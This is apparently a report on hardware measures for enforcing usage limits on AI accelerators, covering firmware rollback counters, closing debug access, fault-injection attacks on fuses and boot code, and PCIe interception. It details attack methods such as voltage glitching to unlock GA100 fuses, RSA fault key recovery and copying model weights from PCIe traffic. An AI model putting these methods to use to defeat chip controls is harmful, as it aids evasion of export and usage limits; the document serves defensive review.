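The manufacturer can make a device raise m automatically or only on an authorised command. MITRE's *MID-030*, from the same catalogue, compares the two. With the automatic method, the device raises m once the new version has passed its start-up checks. This leaves an attacker almost no time to return to the old version, but the operator can't return to it either if a fault appears a week later. Waiting for a command allows a longer trial, but the old version remains usable until the command arrives, and an attacker may be able to block the command.

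Trying new firmware on part of a large fleet first reduces the risk of damaging every machine. Suppose, for illustration, that one accelerator in 500 has a slight difference in its memory that makes the new version fail after several days. In a fleet of 10,000, about 20 would fail. A trial on 500 randomly chosen machines has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of these, and a trial on 2,000 has about a 98 per cent chance. Either trial helps only if it lasts long enough for the failure to appear and the operator does not change m until it ends.

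Caliptra allows a release with version 10 to request a minimum of only 7, which leaves versions 7 to 9 available during a trial. Caliptra's own firmware is an exception, because the ROM requests that the minimum be raised to the image's own version once it has authenticated the image. A manufacturer that wants a trial period for this firmware could first release the fix without changing the security version, then release the same code with a higher one.

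A manufacturer can also return to old code by giving it a new version number, as MITRE points out. This can undo a bad update across a fleet. But the counter check only compares version numbers, so it will accept the old code even if the old flaw is still there.

None of these schedules works on an owner who refuses updates, since even automatic raising begins only when the owner installs the new version.

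### Keeping a recovery copy

A recovery copy of the firmware has to pass the same version check as the main copy, so it won't start if nobody has kept it up to date. This may go unnoticed for months, until the main copy fails.

On Jetson devices with two copies of the configuration table, the older copy determines whether the fuse value can rise. This prevents an update to one copy from making the other unusable. An operator with thousands of servers should check both copies on every machine before raising m.

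The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) is stricter about rollback during updates than during recovery. It says a device's update mechanism "shall be capable of" preventing unauthorised installation of an earlier version with a security weakness, but it only recommends such protection for recovery. It also warns administrators that the version they specify for recovery may be the one the attacker has just exploited. Restoring it could start a cycle of attack and recovery.

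The draft also lets a physically present administrator install an earlier image through a local update, even if the device normally blocks rollback. This exception helps a company whose servers won't start after a bad update, and remote malware can't use it because it requires physical presence. But if the owner is the adversary, a device could follow the guidelines and still let the owner remove a usage limit by installing firmware from before the limit existed.

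### Counters and lists of banned versions

A counter blocks every version below m, including old versions without known flaws. A list of banned versions is more selective. If version 6 has a serious flaw and version 5 doesn't, a list can block version 6 and leave version 5 as a fallback, while a counter would have to rise to 7, which blocks both.

A blocklist needs space for each entry, and the manufacturer has to know every file that belongs on it. Space became a concern for PC manufacturers after the 2020 discovery of BootHole, a flaw in a widely used program that starts Linux. The response added 150 file hashes and three certificates to the blocklist that PCs use in secure boot. These took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available, so Linux developers designed a system of generation numbers, in which raising one number can block many old files.

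A list is also only as secure as its storage, because an attacker who restores last year's list can use any firmware banned since then. Accelerators have relatively few firmware releases, so a manufacturer could reasonably combine the methods, using a fuse counter to raise the minimum version permanently and a short signed list for exceptions. The list would need its own protected version number.

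### Restoring a saved copy of memory

Keeping m in the ordinary flash memory that holds the firmware saves scarce fuses but lets an attacker restore old firmware. The attacker copies the flash while m is 3, then writes that copy back after an update raises m to 7. The device reads m = 3 again and accepts the old firmware.

Signing or encrypting the value doesn't prevent this, because the saved value was genuine when the device wrote it. Petrie describes the same problem for a chip's record of used licences. A signature stops someone from forging a record, but doesn't show whether the record is the latest. Petrie would prefer to use spare fuses, though there may be only tens or hundreds.

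Replay-protected storage provides a counter that can rise far more often. Many phone storage chips and some solid-state drives include a Replay Protected Memory Block. The processor and the storage chip share a secret key, which the manufacturer installs once. For each write, the processor sends the new value, the chip's current write count, and a code computed from both with the key. If the code and count are correct, the chip saves the value and increases the count by one. If an attacker resends a recorded write, the chip rejects it because its count no longer matches.

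For each read, the processor sends a nonce, and the storage chip uses the shared key to authenticate a reply that includes it.

This protection fails if an attacker extracts the shared key from either chip. The processor must also not start if the storage chip is missing or lacks the key. If it treats m as zero in those cases, the attacker only has to fit a blank storage chip. The extra chip is cheap compared with an accelerator, but it gives an owner who can solder another part to attack, and it is easier to replace than a fuse counter inside the accelerator.

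### One flawed release on many chips

Petrie points out that a chip will accept any signed release at or above its stored minimum. A vulnerable release can therefore remain usable indefinitely on chips that never raised their minimum past it.

The chip may never have run the flawed release before. Suppose version 5 contains a flaw that version 6 fixes. Years later, a chip that left the factory with version 4 and m = 4 will still accept version 5, even though the manufacturer has withdrawn it. The owner is moving to a newer version, so the installation doesn't look like a rollback. If version 4 has a working usage limit, the owner can install version 5 and use its flaw to get around the limit.

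A fleet's protection depends on the minimum in each chip. If 9,200 chips in a fleet of 10,000 now have m = 6, the other 800 can still run version 5. Publishing version 6 doesn't raise the minimum in those 800, and the manufacturer can't force an update on a machine that its owner keeps off the network.

For a usage limit, Petrie suggests raising the minimum firmware version on new chips at the factory. For chips already sold, a government could require the update or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives work on a company that expects to keep buying from the manufacturer, but a smuggler who doesn't plan to return has no reason to comply. Petrie also recommends testing each version thoroughly before release, which is worthwhile because an uncooperative owner could exploit any serious mistake for the life of the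 chip.

### Rollback on AMD servers

Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) is AMD's TEE for cloud servers. It encrypts the memory of each customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others, so that the cloud operator can't read it. A small security processor manages the keys and runs AMD firmware. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) found a flaw in how that firmware checked the signatures of components it loaded. AMD had already fixed such flaws, but its first-generation Epyc server processors, called Naples, accepted the older firmware even on an updated machine.

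The researchers used the flaw to run altered firmware and extract the identity keys of three Epyc processors. A customer relies on a processor's identity key to confirm that a server has a genuine AMD processor with SEV. A dishonest operator with an extracted key could run the customer's virtual machine without encryption and still pass the check.

The extracted key could also expose data on a server without the flaw. If a customer had allowed their virtual machine to move between servers, an administrator could ask the server to move it and use the key to pose as the destination. The server would then send the machine's memory in a form the administrator could decrypt. The key could come from any SEV processor, so an attacker needed only one chip that accepted the flawed firmware.

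AMD couldn't add the missing version check with an update, because the code responsible was in ROM. AMD told the researchers that it could change fuses to make the processor require a different signing key, which would block all the old firmware. They examined ten firmware files from five motherboard manufacturers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Changing the signing key would not have cancelled identity keys that attackers had already extracted, since each remained valid for the processor's lifetime.

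Buhren and colleagues proposed making the identity key depend on the firmware version. On Naples, the processor calculated the key from a secret S in its fuses:

identity key = KDF(S).

KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that produces a key from a secret. In the proposed design, the ROM would first combine S with P, the version of the security processor's operating system. That operating system would then combine the result with F, the version of the SEV firmware:

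A = KDF(P, S)

B = KDF(F, A)

identity key = KDF(B).

The ROM would hide S before starting any other code, so old firmware would receive only the secret for its own version and could not calculate the key for a newer one. A customer could ask AMD for the certificate that matches the fixed version, and a key extracted from older firmware would fail the check. Anyone who extracted S could still calculate the key for every version.

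AMD adopted a similar principle in SEV-SNP, the later form of SEV, where the key depends on both the chip's secret and its firmware versions. AMD also added a command that lets an operator, after testing the current firmware, commit to it and prevent a return to earlier versions.

A version-dependent key by itself doesn't stop old firmware from running. Like NVIDIA's certificate revocation, it lets a customer withhold data from the chip but doesn't limit how the owner uses the chip.

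### Microcode and the RTX 3060 driver

AMD had a related problem in 2025 with microcode updates, which change how a processor carries out its instructions. Google researchers found that several generations of AMD's Zen processors checked microcode signatures with an unsuitable function that relied on a key from a published example. Anyone who knew the key could construct different microcode that passed the check. In a demonstration, the researchers made the random number instruction always return 4. They needed administrator access to the host, which a cloud operator has.

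A version counter couldn't have prevented this, because an attacker who can write their own microcode can also give it a high version number. AMD issued a microcode update with a better check, but a processor loses its microcode updates when the power goes off and restarts with the version built into the silicon. The motherboard's firmware therefore has to install the fix at every boot, before an attacker can load anything else, and restoring old motherboard firmware could bring back the vulnerable check. AMD let SEV-SNP customers confirm through attestation that the fix was in place.

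NVIDIA designed the GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, and said that the driver, the chip and its firmware worked together to enforce this limit. In March 2021, NVIDIA published a test driver that accidentally included internal code removing the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.

Owners of existing cards could keep using the test driver without forging a signature or damaging the card, and NVIDIA had no way to make them update. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May needed a newer driver with a revised limit. In effect, NVIDIA raised the minimum driver version for new cards but not for those already sold, which is the situation Petrie warns about. NVIDIA had supplied the unlocked version itself, whereas the usual concern is that an attacker will find a flaw.

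### Checking the stored minimum

A reviewer should ask for the stored minimum version as well as the running version. A server that runs version 9 today can return to version 3 tomorrow if its minimum is still 3. An inventory that records only running versions would show two servers as identical even if only one blocks the old firmware.

Some devices let software read the stored security version. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version* describes separate functions to read and set the version in an accelerator's fuses. An honest operator can use the read function to check a fleet. If the owner is the adversary, the reviewer needs the value in a signed attestation report, because the owner could alter the software that displays it. Caliptra includes the effective minimum security version in its measurements, and records it as zero if rollback protection is off.

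The reviewer should ask for this value for every component that has firmware, along with the number of steps left in each counter. Caliptra can skip the check on individual components that have no counter assigned. It also has a fuse that turns off rollback protection completely, which should never be set on a production device. On Jetson, the corresponding mistake is leaving a fuse unburned. The reviewer therefore needs to know which kind of fuse the product has to tell whether a 0 means that protection is on.

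A test should then confirm that the device enforces the number. On a spare production unit with m = 7, the tester tries to start correctly signed copies of versions 6 and 7. The device should reject version 6 and accept version 7. The tester should repeat this through the normal update tool, by writing directly to the firmware memory, and through any recovery or network start-up route. MITRE records flaws in a Diebold Nixdorf cash-machine component that let attackers bypass its anti-rollback mechanism, so a counter alone is not enough.

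If the minimum version m is in rewritable storage, the tester should also save a copy of that storage, raise m, restore the copy and restart the device. If the device then accepts version 6, it has no effective rollback protection, whatever minimum it reported before the test.

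## Closing debug access and protecting fuses

A chip rejects old firmware by comparing version numbers, but someone with a working debug interface can halt the processor before the comparison, change the result and let the program continue. Manufacturers therefore close debug access before they sell a chip, usually by burning fuses. Debug access stays closed only if nobody can change those fuses or make the chip misread them.

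### What debug access allows

JTAG, the most common debug interface, is a standard set of four or five connections between a chip and test equipment. An engineer can use it to stop a processor, run it one instruction at a time, read and write its memory, and load a new program. Many chips also have scan chains, which link internal storage cells in a line so that a tester can shift their contents out and new values in. An attacker with the same access could copy keys, switch off a usage limit or read model weights from memory. A signature check wouldn't stop them, because they could change the program after the check.

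Factories need this access because some of the billions of transistors on a large die come out faulty. The manufacturer has to find out which parts of each die work before deciding which product to sell it as. It also has to write calibration values and an identity key into each chip, often before the chip has any firmware.

Chips therefore pass through lifecycle states, and the manufacturer burns fuses to move a chip from one state to the next. The details vary, but this is a typical sequence:

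| State | Who has the chip | Debug access | Change that starts the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Chip factory | Full | None |
| Test | Chip factory and board maker | Full at first, then only to parts without secrets | The factory burns settings and keys |
| Production | Buyer | None, or only with the manufacturer's permission | The factory burns fuses that close the ports and lock other fuses |
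| Return for repair | Manufacturer's laboratory | Some or all of it restored | The manufacturer sends a signed permission or burns another fuse |

Some small chips offer their buyers a similar choice. mkesenheimer explains in *Attacking the STM32F4 with the PicoGlitcher* that the STM32F4 family of microcontrollers (small processors with their own memory) has three settings. At the open setting, anyone can read the stored program. At the middle setting, a debugger can reach the working memory but not the stored program. Returning from the middle setting to the open one erases the program, and the closed setting is permanent.

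### When a faulty chip comes back

If the manufacturer has closed debug access permanently, its engineers can run only the tests in the signed firmware, and a chip too damaged to start can't run those. In an invented example, a manufacturer sells 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and 2 per cent come back. If the built-in tests explain four in five of the failures, 400 boards worth $12 million remain unexplained. The manufacturer might have replaced those boards even with debug access. Not knowing why they failed could cost more, because the same fault may be developing in thousands of others.

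Authenticated unlocking lets the manufacturer reopen a closed debug port. The chip sends its identity and a nonce to the manufacturer, which confirms that the chip is in its laboratory and signs a permission containing the identity and nonce. The chip checks the signature, hides or erases its secrets, and opens the port until the next reset. Because the permission is tied to one chip and one nonce, nobody can use it on another chip or use it again.

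The manufacturer now has another private key to protect, and anyone who steals it can open every chip that trusts it. An owner who wants to remove a usage limit could also try to bribe an employee or pretend a working chip is faulty. *Failure Is Not an Option* (Grand and Wouters, 2026) lists passwords as another method chip makers use. Sharing one password across a whole product line would be a poor choice, since one leak would open all the chips.

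Attackers can also unlock a chip while suppressing the erasure that should accompany unlocking. *Unlock the Door to my Secrets, but don't Forget to Glitch* (Schink, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such attacks. The chip should therefore confirm that the secrets are gone before it opens the port, instead of only starting the erasure first.

Permanently closing debug access can also hurt honest owners. Grand and Wouters's project began with an email from a man who needed to get into his own cryptocurrency wallet because he had probably thrown out the recovery phrase. Data centres have less to lose because they normally keep copies of model weights elsewhere.

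### Reading the fuses at power-up

A fuse usually controls a debug port through a register. When the power comes on, a small circuit senses whether each fuse has burned and copies the result into the register as a 0 or a 1. The rest of the chip uses the register until the next reset. Sensing is slow and needs a steady voltage, so repeating it whenever part of the chip needed the setting would be impractical.

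A wrong value in the register has the same effect as a wrong fuse. An attacker who can disturb the chip for an instant while it copies the fuses may therefore open the debug port until the next reset, without changing the fuses. The copying happens at a fairly predictable time, before any firmware that could detect the error has started.

Even a correctly copied setting can fail to protect the chip, because the start-up code still has to read the register and decide what to do. A fault during that decision can make the processor take the wrong branch.

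MITRE's *TID-105* lists three ways to cause such faults: disturbing the supply voltage, sending an electromagnetic pulse into the chip, and shining light on the silicon. All three need physical access and usually a lot of trial and error. But software can sometimes change the supply voltage, because many large chips adjust their own voltage as they work. If a design lets the host control the voltage regulators, a remote intruder may be able to cause faults.

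### The factory loader on NVIDIA's Tegra X2

The Tegra X2 is an NVIDIA chip that combines ordinary processors with a small GPU. Tesla has used it for Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz for its dashboard displays. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner and colleagues showed that a voltage fault could re-enable a start-up program that NVIDIA had disabled with fuses.

NVIDIA included a loader in the boot ROM for testing chips at the factory. It accepts code over a serial port and runs it with the processor's highest privileges. It checks the code only with a simple checksum, which detects transmission errors but doesn't show who wrote the code. On the chips NVIDIA sells, the boot ROM reads the fuse settings and skips the loader. The researchers disturbed the voltage while the boot ROM was making that decision, which caused the processor to enter the loader.

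The researchers' equipment ran attempts automatically for about eight hours before one succeeded. Once they knew when to cause the fault, an attack usually took less than two seconds. They copied the whole boot ROM and the keys stored in the fuses, then used the keys to decrypt the NVIDIA firmware that loads next. An attacker could also leave a small implant on the board that repeats the fault at every start.

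NVIDIA reproduced the attack and confirmed that fault injection affected the X2 and earlier Tegra chips. It told the researchers that newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For existing products, it suggested covering the circuit board with tough epoxy or metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues pointed out that someone attacking just one device could move the chip to their own circuit board.

The loader should also have checked a signature. An attacker who got past the fuse setting would then have needed a second fault or a flaw in the signature check to run their own code. NVIDIA already knew about several defences against faults. The researchers found many of them in leaked boot code for an updated version of the Tegra X1, the X2's predecessor, but the X2 did not use them.

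### The RP2350 hacking challenge

Raspberry Pi released the RP2350 microcontroller in August 2024 with secure boot and detectors for voltage faults. Two independent security firms had tested both features for months beforehand, according to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*. Raspberry Pi then offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory.

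Nobody succeeded within the first month. Raspberry Pi doubled the prize, extended the deadline to the end of the year, and received four valid entries. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company paid the full prize for each, $80,000 in total. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired, found a fifth attack. All five attacks need physical access to the chip.

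| Found by | Method | Result | Protection for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage fault while the chip copies its settings | Debug port opens whatever the stored settings are | None |
| Marius Muench | Voltage fault in the USB start-up code | Unsigned code runs | Turning off one kind of restart |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse on exposed silicon | Unsigned code runs | None |
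| Hextree | Two electromagnetic faults | Locked memory becomes readable and writable | Turning off USB start-up, which also prevents USB updates |
| IOActive | Ion beam on the memory cells | Stored bits become readable in pairs | Storing secrets in a different form |

Raspberry Pi had expected attackers to interfere with the chip as it copied its settings. The chip therefore read a guard word beside each important value, a known value that should come out wrong if the power failed. But the memory could keep returning the last value it had read. Cullen interrupted the power just after the chip had read a guard word, so the guard check passed and the chip copied the guard word into its settings. That value turned off the Arm processors and left the debug port open. The chip started on its other processors, which use the RISC-V design, and Cullen could read the secret. A guard word that closed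 the debug port when copied into the wrong place would have been safer.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists later revisions of the chip that fix four of the attacks, but none that fixes IOActive's.

IOActive read the RP2350's antifuse memory directly. Unlike an ordinary fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator and conducts once programming punctures the insulation. Manufacturers have long sold antifuse memory as a secure place for keys. Under an ion beam, however, connected and unconnected parts of a circuit hold different amounts of charge and look lighter or darker, which lets an attacker tell the cells apart.

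The published method reads two neighbouring cells together, returning 0 if both contain 0, and 1 otherwise. According to IOActive's *New Academic Paper* (2025), preparing the chip takes a day and the work on the machine takes a few hours. An attacker who has practised on blank chips needs only one target chip. The effort would be worthwhile for a key shared by a whole product line, but less often for one that belongs to a single chip.

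Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as either 01 or 10. The machine reads both pairs as 1, so the attacker learns nothing, but this doubles the memory the secret needs. An attacker might still separate the two cells by editing the circuit with the same ion beam. IOActive expected its method to work on antifuses generally, but at the time of the challenge it had tried only this memory design, on a 40-nanometre chip with much larger features than those of recent accelerators.

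### Writing locked fuses on the GA100

A researcher called Kate built on Jon Pry's June 2026 paper and published an attack that permanently changes the fuses of a GA100, the chip in NVIDIA's A100 accelerator. Kate used CMP 170HX mining cards, the same model that Pry had partly unlocked with software.

The chip has 16,384 fuses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*. They determine how much memory and how many compute units work, and whether features such as NVLink and fourth-generation PCIe are available. Users can normally read these fuses but not write them. Kate disturbed the supply voltage during start-up until the circuit that controls the fuses accepted writes. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board that caused the disturbance. This kind of work may therefore require less electronics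 expertise than it used to.

Nine of ten cards reached 80 gigabytes of working memory, and one reached 64. The unlocked cards had 120 to 126 working compute units, more than the A100's 108. In one benchmark of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, a card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second, compared with about 72.5 trillion for an A100.

That benchmark didn't use the tensor cores, so it tells us little about how fast the card runs AI models. Tom's Hardware says Kate's best card has the full feature set, but TechRadar reports that Kate marked memory error correction, the A100's partitioning feature and the video units as untested. NVLink still needed more work on the board, and so did fourth-generation PCIe on cards without the extra components. TechRadar's account is more convincing because it relies on Kate's own list. Nobody has yet shown that an unlocked card can replace an A100 in a server.

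Kate told NVIDIA about the flaw, then published it after another researcher had found it independently. NVIDIA hasn't commented publicly. It can't repair the chips already sold because the flaw is in the silicon.

### Unlocking 1,000 cards

Each card took between 1 and 48 hours. For 1,000 cards, that gives

1,000 × 1 = 1,000 hours

1,000 × 48 = 48,000 hours.

If a technician had to work throughout at $100 an hour, labour would cost $100 to $4,800 per card, or $100,000 to $4.8 million in total. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is between half a year and 24 years of one person's time. These ranges don't give the average, which depends on how many cards are slow.

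Some of those hours are probably waiting time, since the equipment can repeat attempts without supervision. If each card needed only two hours of a technician's attention, the labour would fall to 2,000 hours, or $200,000. The equipment might still run for much longer, and in the slowest case, finishing within 30 days would take about 67 sets running day and night.

Pry's software attack needs almost no labour per card, so an owner would presumably use it first and turn to the fuses only for what it can't unlock. Even $4,800 may be worth paying, since Tom's Hardware puts a mining card at $2,500 to $3,000 and an 80-gigabyte A100 at $20,000 or more. However, these are volatile second-hand prices, and an unlocked card is not equal to an A100. The estimate leaves out cards ruined by the work, which is a risk because each card needs its own adjustments and a wrongly burned fuse is permanent. With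 only ten cards in the sample, the share with less than 80 gigabytes could plausibly be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

### Should burning a fuse only add restrictions?

Kate argues that burning a fuse should only ever make a chip more restricted. On the GA100, an operator can "relax restrictions by blowing more fuses", as TechRadar quotes Kate. To put the rule exactly, let F be the set of burned fuses and P(F) the set of things the chip then permits. For any larger set of burned fuses G that includes all of F, the rule requires

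P(G) ⊆ P(F).

So burning more fuses never makes the chip permit anything new. An attacker with complete control over fuse writing could damage the chip or disable features, but couldn't unlock anything. On a GA100 designed this way, Kate could have turned off more memory but not turned any back on.

Manufacturers sometimes have good reasons to burn a fuse that adds something to a chip. Memory makers, for example, burn fuses to replace a faulty row of cells with a spare. They can finish these repairs and lock the repair fuses before selling the chip. If the memory also allows repairs after sale, the design can let a spare row replace a faulty one without letting total capacity exceed the product's limit.

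The rule is harder to apply to returned chips. A signed permission that lasts until the next reset complies because it burns no fuse, but a badly damaged chip may not be able to check the signature. The manufacturer could add a fuse that opens debug access and permanently disables the identity key and most of the arithmetic units. This breaks the rule because the chip then permits debugging, but it may still be acceptable if the chip erases its other secrets first, since an owner trying to escape a usage limit gains nothing from an accelerator that can no longer compute.

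The rule also has a commercial cost. A manufacturer that has burned fuses to turn a good die into a cheaper version can't restore it when demand for the more expensive product rises. It has to either wait for firm orders before burning the fuses or sometimes waste good silicon. This seems acceptable for a chip that has to enforce a limit against its owner.

The rule stops attackers from gaining access by burning more fuses, but not by making the chip misread them. A chip that gains restrictions as its fuses burn is most open when blank, so a fault that makes burned fuses look blank can open it again. A designer can instead keep a blank chip closed until the factory sends a secret code to begin testing. Burning the fuse that begins testing then adds permissions, which breaks the rule, but the chip has no keys or customer data to steal at that stage.

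### Defences against faults

Complementary encoding stores a setting together with its opposite. Suppose 10 means "closed" and 01 means "open". A fault that makes every bit read as 0 produces 00, and one that makes every bit read as 1 produces 11. Both are invalid, and the chip should treat any invalid value as closed. Longer patterns that differ in many bits make it even harder for a fault to turn one valid setting into the other.

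On the STM32F4, any unrecognised value selects the middle setting, so a random error in the fully open or fully closed pattern is likely to select it. mkesenheimer considers a fault more likely to move the chip from closed to middle than to open it completely. The middle setting is safer than the open one, but it still gives a debugger access to working memory.

Repeating a check forces the attacker to cause more than one fault. If each fault succeeds with probability p and the checks are independent, an attacker gets past k checks with probability pᵏ. With p = 1/1,000 and ten attempts a second, an attacker needs about 100 seconds on average to get past one check and about 28 hours to get past two.

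An attacker who learns when the checks happen is much more likely to succeed. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux attacked a security chip that a cryptocurrency wallet uses to protect its keys. They scanned the chip with single laser pulses for several weeks but failed to read a protected page. They then recorded the chip's power use 100,000 times with a page open and 100,000 times with it locked. Comparing the averages revealed two moments when the chip handled the lock setting. Two laser pulses at those moments let them read the page 99 per cent of the time, though the attack did not expose the pages for permanently protected private keys. The researchers reported the attack to the manufacturer, Analog Devices, before publishing it.

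Random delays make the right moment to attack a check harder to find. If the check can happen at any of 100 equally likely times, an attacker who guesses the time needs about 100 times as many attempts. But Hextree found that measurements from outside the RP2350 could reveal its delays, which would let an attacker time the attack without guessing.

Voltage and clock sensors can reset the chip when they detect a disturbance. At their highest sensitivity, the RP2350's detectors caught many voltage faults but missed enough to leave attacks feasible. Muench and colleagues explain that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, but the USB start-up code ran more slowly. An electromagnetic pulse could also cause a fault away from the detectors without triggering them. An accelerator's power use can change suddenly during ordinary work, so a very sensitive detector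 might interrupt legitimate jobs. NVIDIA has patented a design in which circuits on one power supply monitor another.

Chips made for security can have weaknesses too. In *How Primitive but How Effective*, Daněk and Novotný tested the Microchip CEC1702, a microcontroller with dedicated hardware for encryption and signatures. They disturbed its voltage while it performed private-key calculations with RSA, a widely used signature method. On three samples, about 40 to 50 per cent of attempts produced a wrong result, and the same settings worked on all three. Researchers identified a different chip, the CEC1736, on the H100, so these figures don't measure the H100's resistance to this attack.

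A wrong result can reveal an RSA private key. The public key includes n = p × q, where p and q are secret prime numbers. To save time, the chip calculates one part of the answer with p and the other with q. Suppose a fault spoils only the part with p. If c is the input, m′ the faulty answer and e the public exponent, then c − (m′)ᵉ is divisible by q but not by p. The attacker can therefore calculate

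q = gcd(c − (m′)ᵉ, n),

where gcd means the greatest common divisor. Dividing n by q gives p, and the two primes give the private key.

A chip can prevent this particular attack by checking each answer with the public key before releasing it. The researchers also had an advantage because they wrote the test program and had it signal when the calculation began. Someone attacking finished firmware would first have to find that moment.

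Testing can start before the manufacturer makes any chips. *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a method, developed with Graz University of Technology, that analyses a processor's design and boot code together. CEA-List says the method produced the world's first demonstration that a processor and its boot code were robust against fault injection. Such a result applies only to the faults that were modelled, so physical testing is still necessary.

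### Testing that debug access is closed

A reviewer should begin with a list of every debug port on the board, including those of the BMC, the network card and any external root-of-trust chip. The manufacturer should state how it closes each one and what can reopen it. The list should also cover factory programs that remain in the boot ROM, because a reviewer who looks only for physical ports would miss a loader like the Tegra X2's.

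The next step is to try each port on production units bought through an ordinary supplier. The tester should connect during power-up, normal operation, reset and recovery, and after a failed start, because some ports close only once firmware is running. A closed port may still return the chip's model number, but it should not let the tester halt a processor, read memory or load code.

If the product has authenticated unlocking, the tester should try to unlock a chip with a permission meant for another chip, one that the same chip has already used, and one with a wrong signature. The chip should reject all three. The tester should then start an unlock with a valid permission, cut the power while the chip is erasing its secrets, and confirm that the debug port doesn't open while any secrets remain. The chip's attestation report should show its lifecycle state and whether debug access is open.

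The reviewer needs both the values stored in the fuses and the values the chip loaded from them into its registers. If they differ, the chip either misread a fuse or has a way to override it. The manufacturer should also provide a table showing what burning each fuse changes, so the reviewer can look for any fuse that relaxes a restriction. The tester should then try to write a locked fuse on a spare unit.

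An independent laboratory should test resistance to faults and report how many attempts it made, at which stages and by which methods. If N similar attempts all fail, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/N. After a million failures, the rate could still be as high as three in a million. At that rate, an attacker making ten attempts a second would succeed after about nine hours on average.

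A public challenge can add useful evidence, but a lack of winners should be interpreted carefully. The first RP2350 challenge had no winners after a month but four by the end of the year. In its second challenge, Raspberry Pi asked for a way to extract an encryption key by observing the chip as it works. Nobody had won after almost six months, so Raspberry Pi removed one of the defences to make the challenge easier (Raspberry Pi, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). A reviewer can learn more from a challenge if the organiser reports how many people tried and what equipment they used.

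## Protecting traffic on the PCIe link

Even an accelerator with genuine firmware and closed debug ports receives model weights, prompts and commands over PCIe. On an unprotected link, anyone with a device on the wires can read or change them. Encryption can prevent this, but it does much less against a compromised network card, which already has a legitimate place on the bus.

### Packets and interposers

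PCIe divides data into packets. Each packet has a header giving its type, length and other details, and many also carry data. Three kinds do most of the work:

- A write contains an address and the data to store there.
- A read request contains an address, the amount of data wanted, and a tag, a short number that identifies the request.
- A completion returns the data with the same tag, so the requester can match it to the request.

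Either end of the link can send reads and writes. To load a model, the processor typically sends the accelerator a short command, and the accelerator fetches the weights from the host's memory by direct memory access (DMA). *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives a maximum of 512 bytes of data per packet, so a gigabyte takes about two million packets.

Weights cross the link mainly when a model starts. Prompts and answers cross it while the model runs, along with commands and the small programs that the accelerator executes. On the H100, the link also carries the firmware images that NVIDIA's driver supplies.

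An interposer sits between the two ends and can interfere with these packets in several ways.

| Action | Possible result on an unprotected link | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The attacker copies weights or prompts | Encryption |
| Alter | A weight or command changes on the way | Authentication tag |
| Drop | An order to erase memory never arrives | Message counter, once a later message arrives |
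| Delay | Data arrives after it has gone out of date | Time limits |
| Reorder | A program starts before its data arrives | Message counter |
| Replay | An old command runs a second time | Message counter |
| Impersonate | A false accelerator receives the weights | Device authentication |

An interposer can also cut the link altogether, which no encryption can prevent.

### The Hermes attack

At USENIX Security 2021, Zhu and colleagues showed how much an attacker can learn just by observing PCIe traffic. In their scenario, a company licenses a product containing a private model, and a customer copies the model to avoid the annual fee. The customer can't break into the host or the GPU but has physical access to the PCIe link between them.

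The researchers placed a protocol analyser, an instrument for debugging PCIe, between a host and each of three consumer NVIDIA cards. They first recorded the traffic from models they already knew, and learned from it the layout of NVIDIA's undocumented commands and which GPU program corresponded to which type of neural network layer. They then recorded the traffic from an unknown model as it processed a single image.

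Only 1 to 2 per cent of the packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. The researchers used the tags to match completions to requests, picked out the commands, and rebuilt each model in 5 to 17 minutes. They tested each copy on 10,000 images.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit recogniser | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% |
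| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% |

The copies lacked the originals' dropout layers, but those do nothing after training.

These models are tiny by current standards. The analyser could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction, and the traffic from a 500-megabyte version of VGG16 slightly exceeded that limit. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Zhu and colleagues pointed to a larger analyser and suggested capturing a model a few layers at a time, so limited storage makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

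They also considered disguising the commands or mixing in false ones, and concluded that this would make the attack harder but not prevent it. Encryption would prevent it, but the GPUs they tested had no hardware for encrypting the traffic. The H100 does, so the attack as they performed it belongs to an earlier generation of GPUs. However, an H100 with its confidential mode switched off still exchanges unencrypted data with the host.

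### Agreeing on keys

Before two devices can encrypt their traffic, they must agree on a shared key over the same wires that the interposer is monitoring. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard way for server components to do this. On the H100, NVIDIA's driver starts the session from inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host processor's TEE protects. The GSP, which manages the chip, responds on the accelerator's behalf.

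A typical SPDM session begins like this:

1. The device sends certificates that link its public key to its manufacturer.
2. The driver picks a secret random number a and sends gᵃ mod p, where g and p are public numbers and p is a very large prime.
3. The device picks its own secret b and sends gᵇ mod p.
4. The device signs the exchange, and the driver checks the signature against the certificates.
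5. Both sides calculate the same secret, gᵃᵇ mod p, and derive their keys from it.

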